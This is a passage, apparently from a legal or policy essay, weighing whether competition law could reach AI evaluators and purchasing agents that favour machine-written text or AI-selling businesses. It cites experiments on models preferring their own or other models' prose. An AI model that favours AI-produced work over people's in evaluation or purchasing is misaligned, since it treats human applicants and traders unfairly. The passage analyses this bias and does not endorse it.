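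The evidence would be a greater obstacle than the law. Żatuchin found that models in the product experiment hardly favoured their own texts, and Popov's newer results differ between companies. Competition law also protects the market rather than fairness between applicants, so a rival maker of writing software would be a more natural claimant than the bookkeeper. If she had used no model, she would be complaining that the evaluator favours every company's machine prose over hers, which harms no competitor. The textile trader's position is only slightly better. He competes with the businesses that sell through AI agents, but a purchasing agent that prefers all of them equally gives its developer no special advantage.
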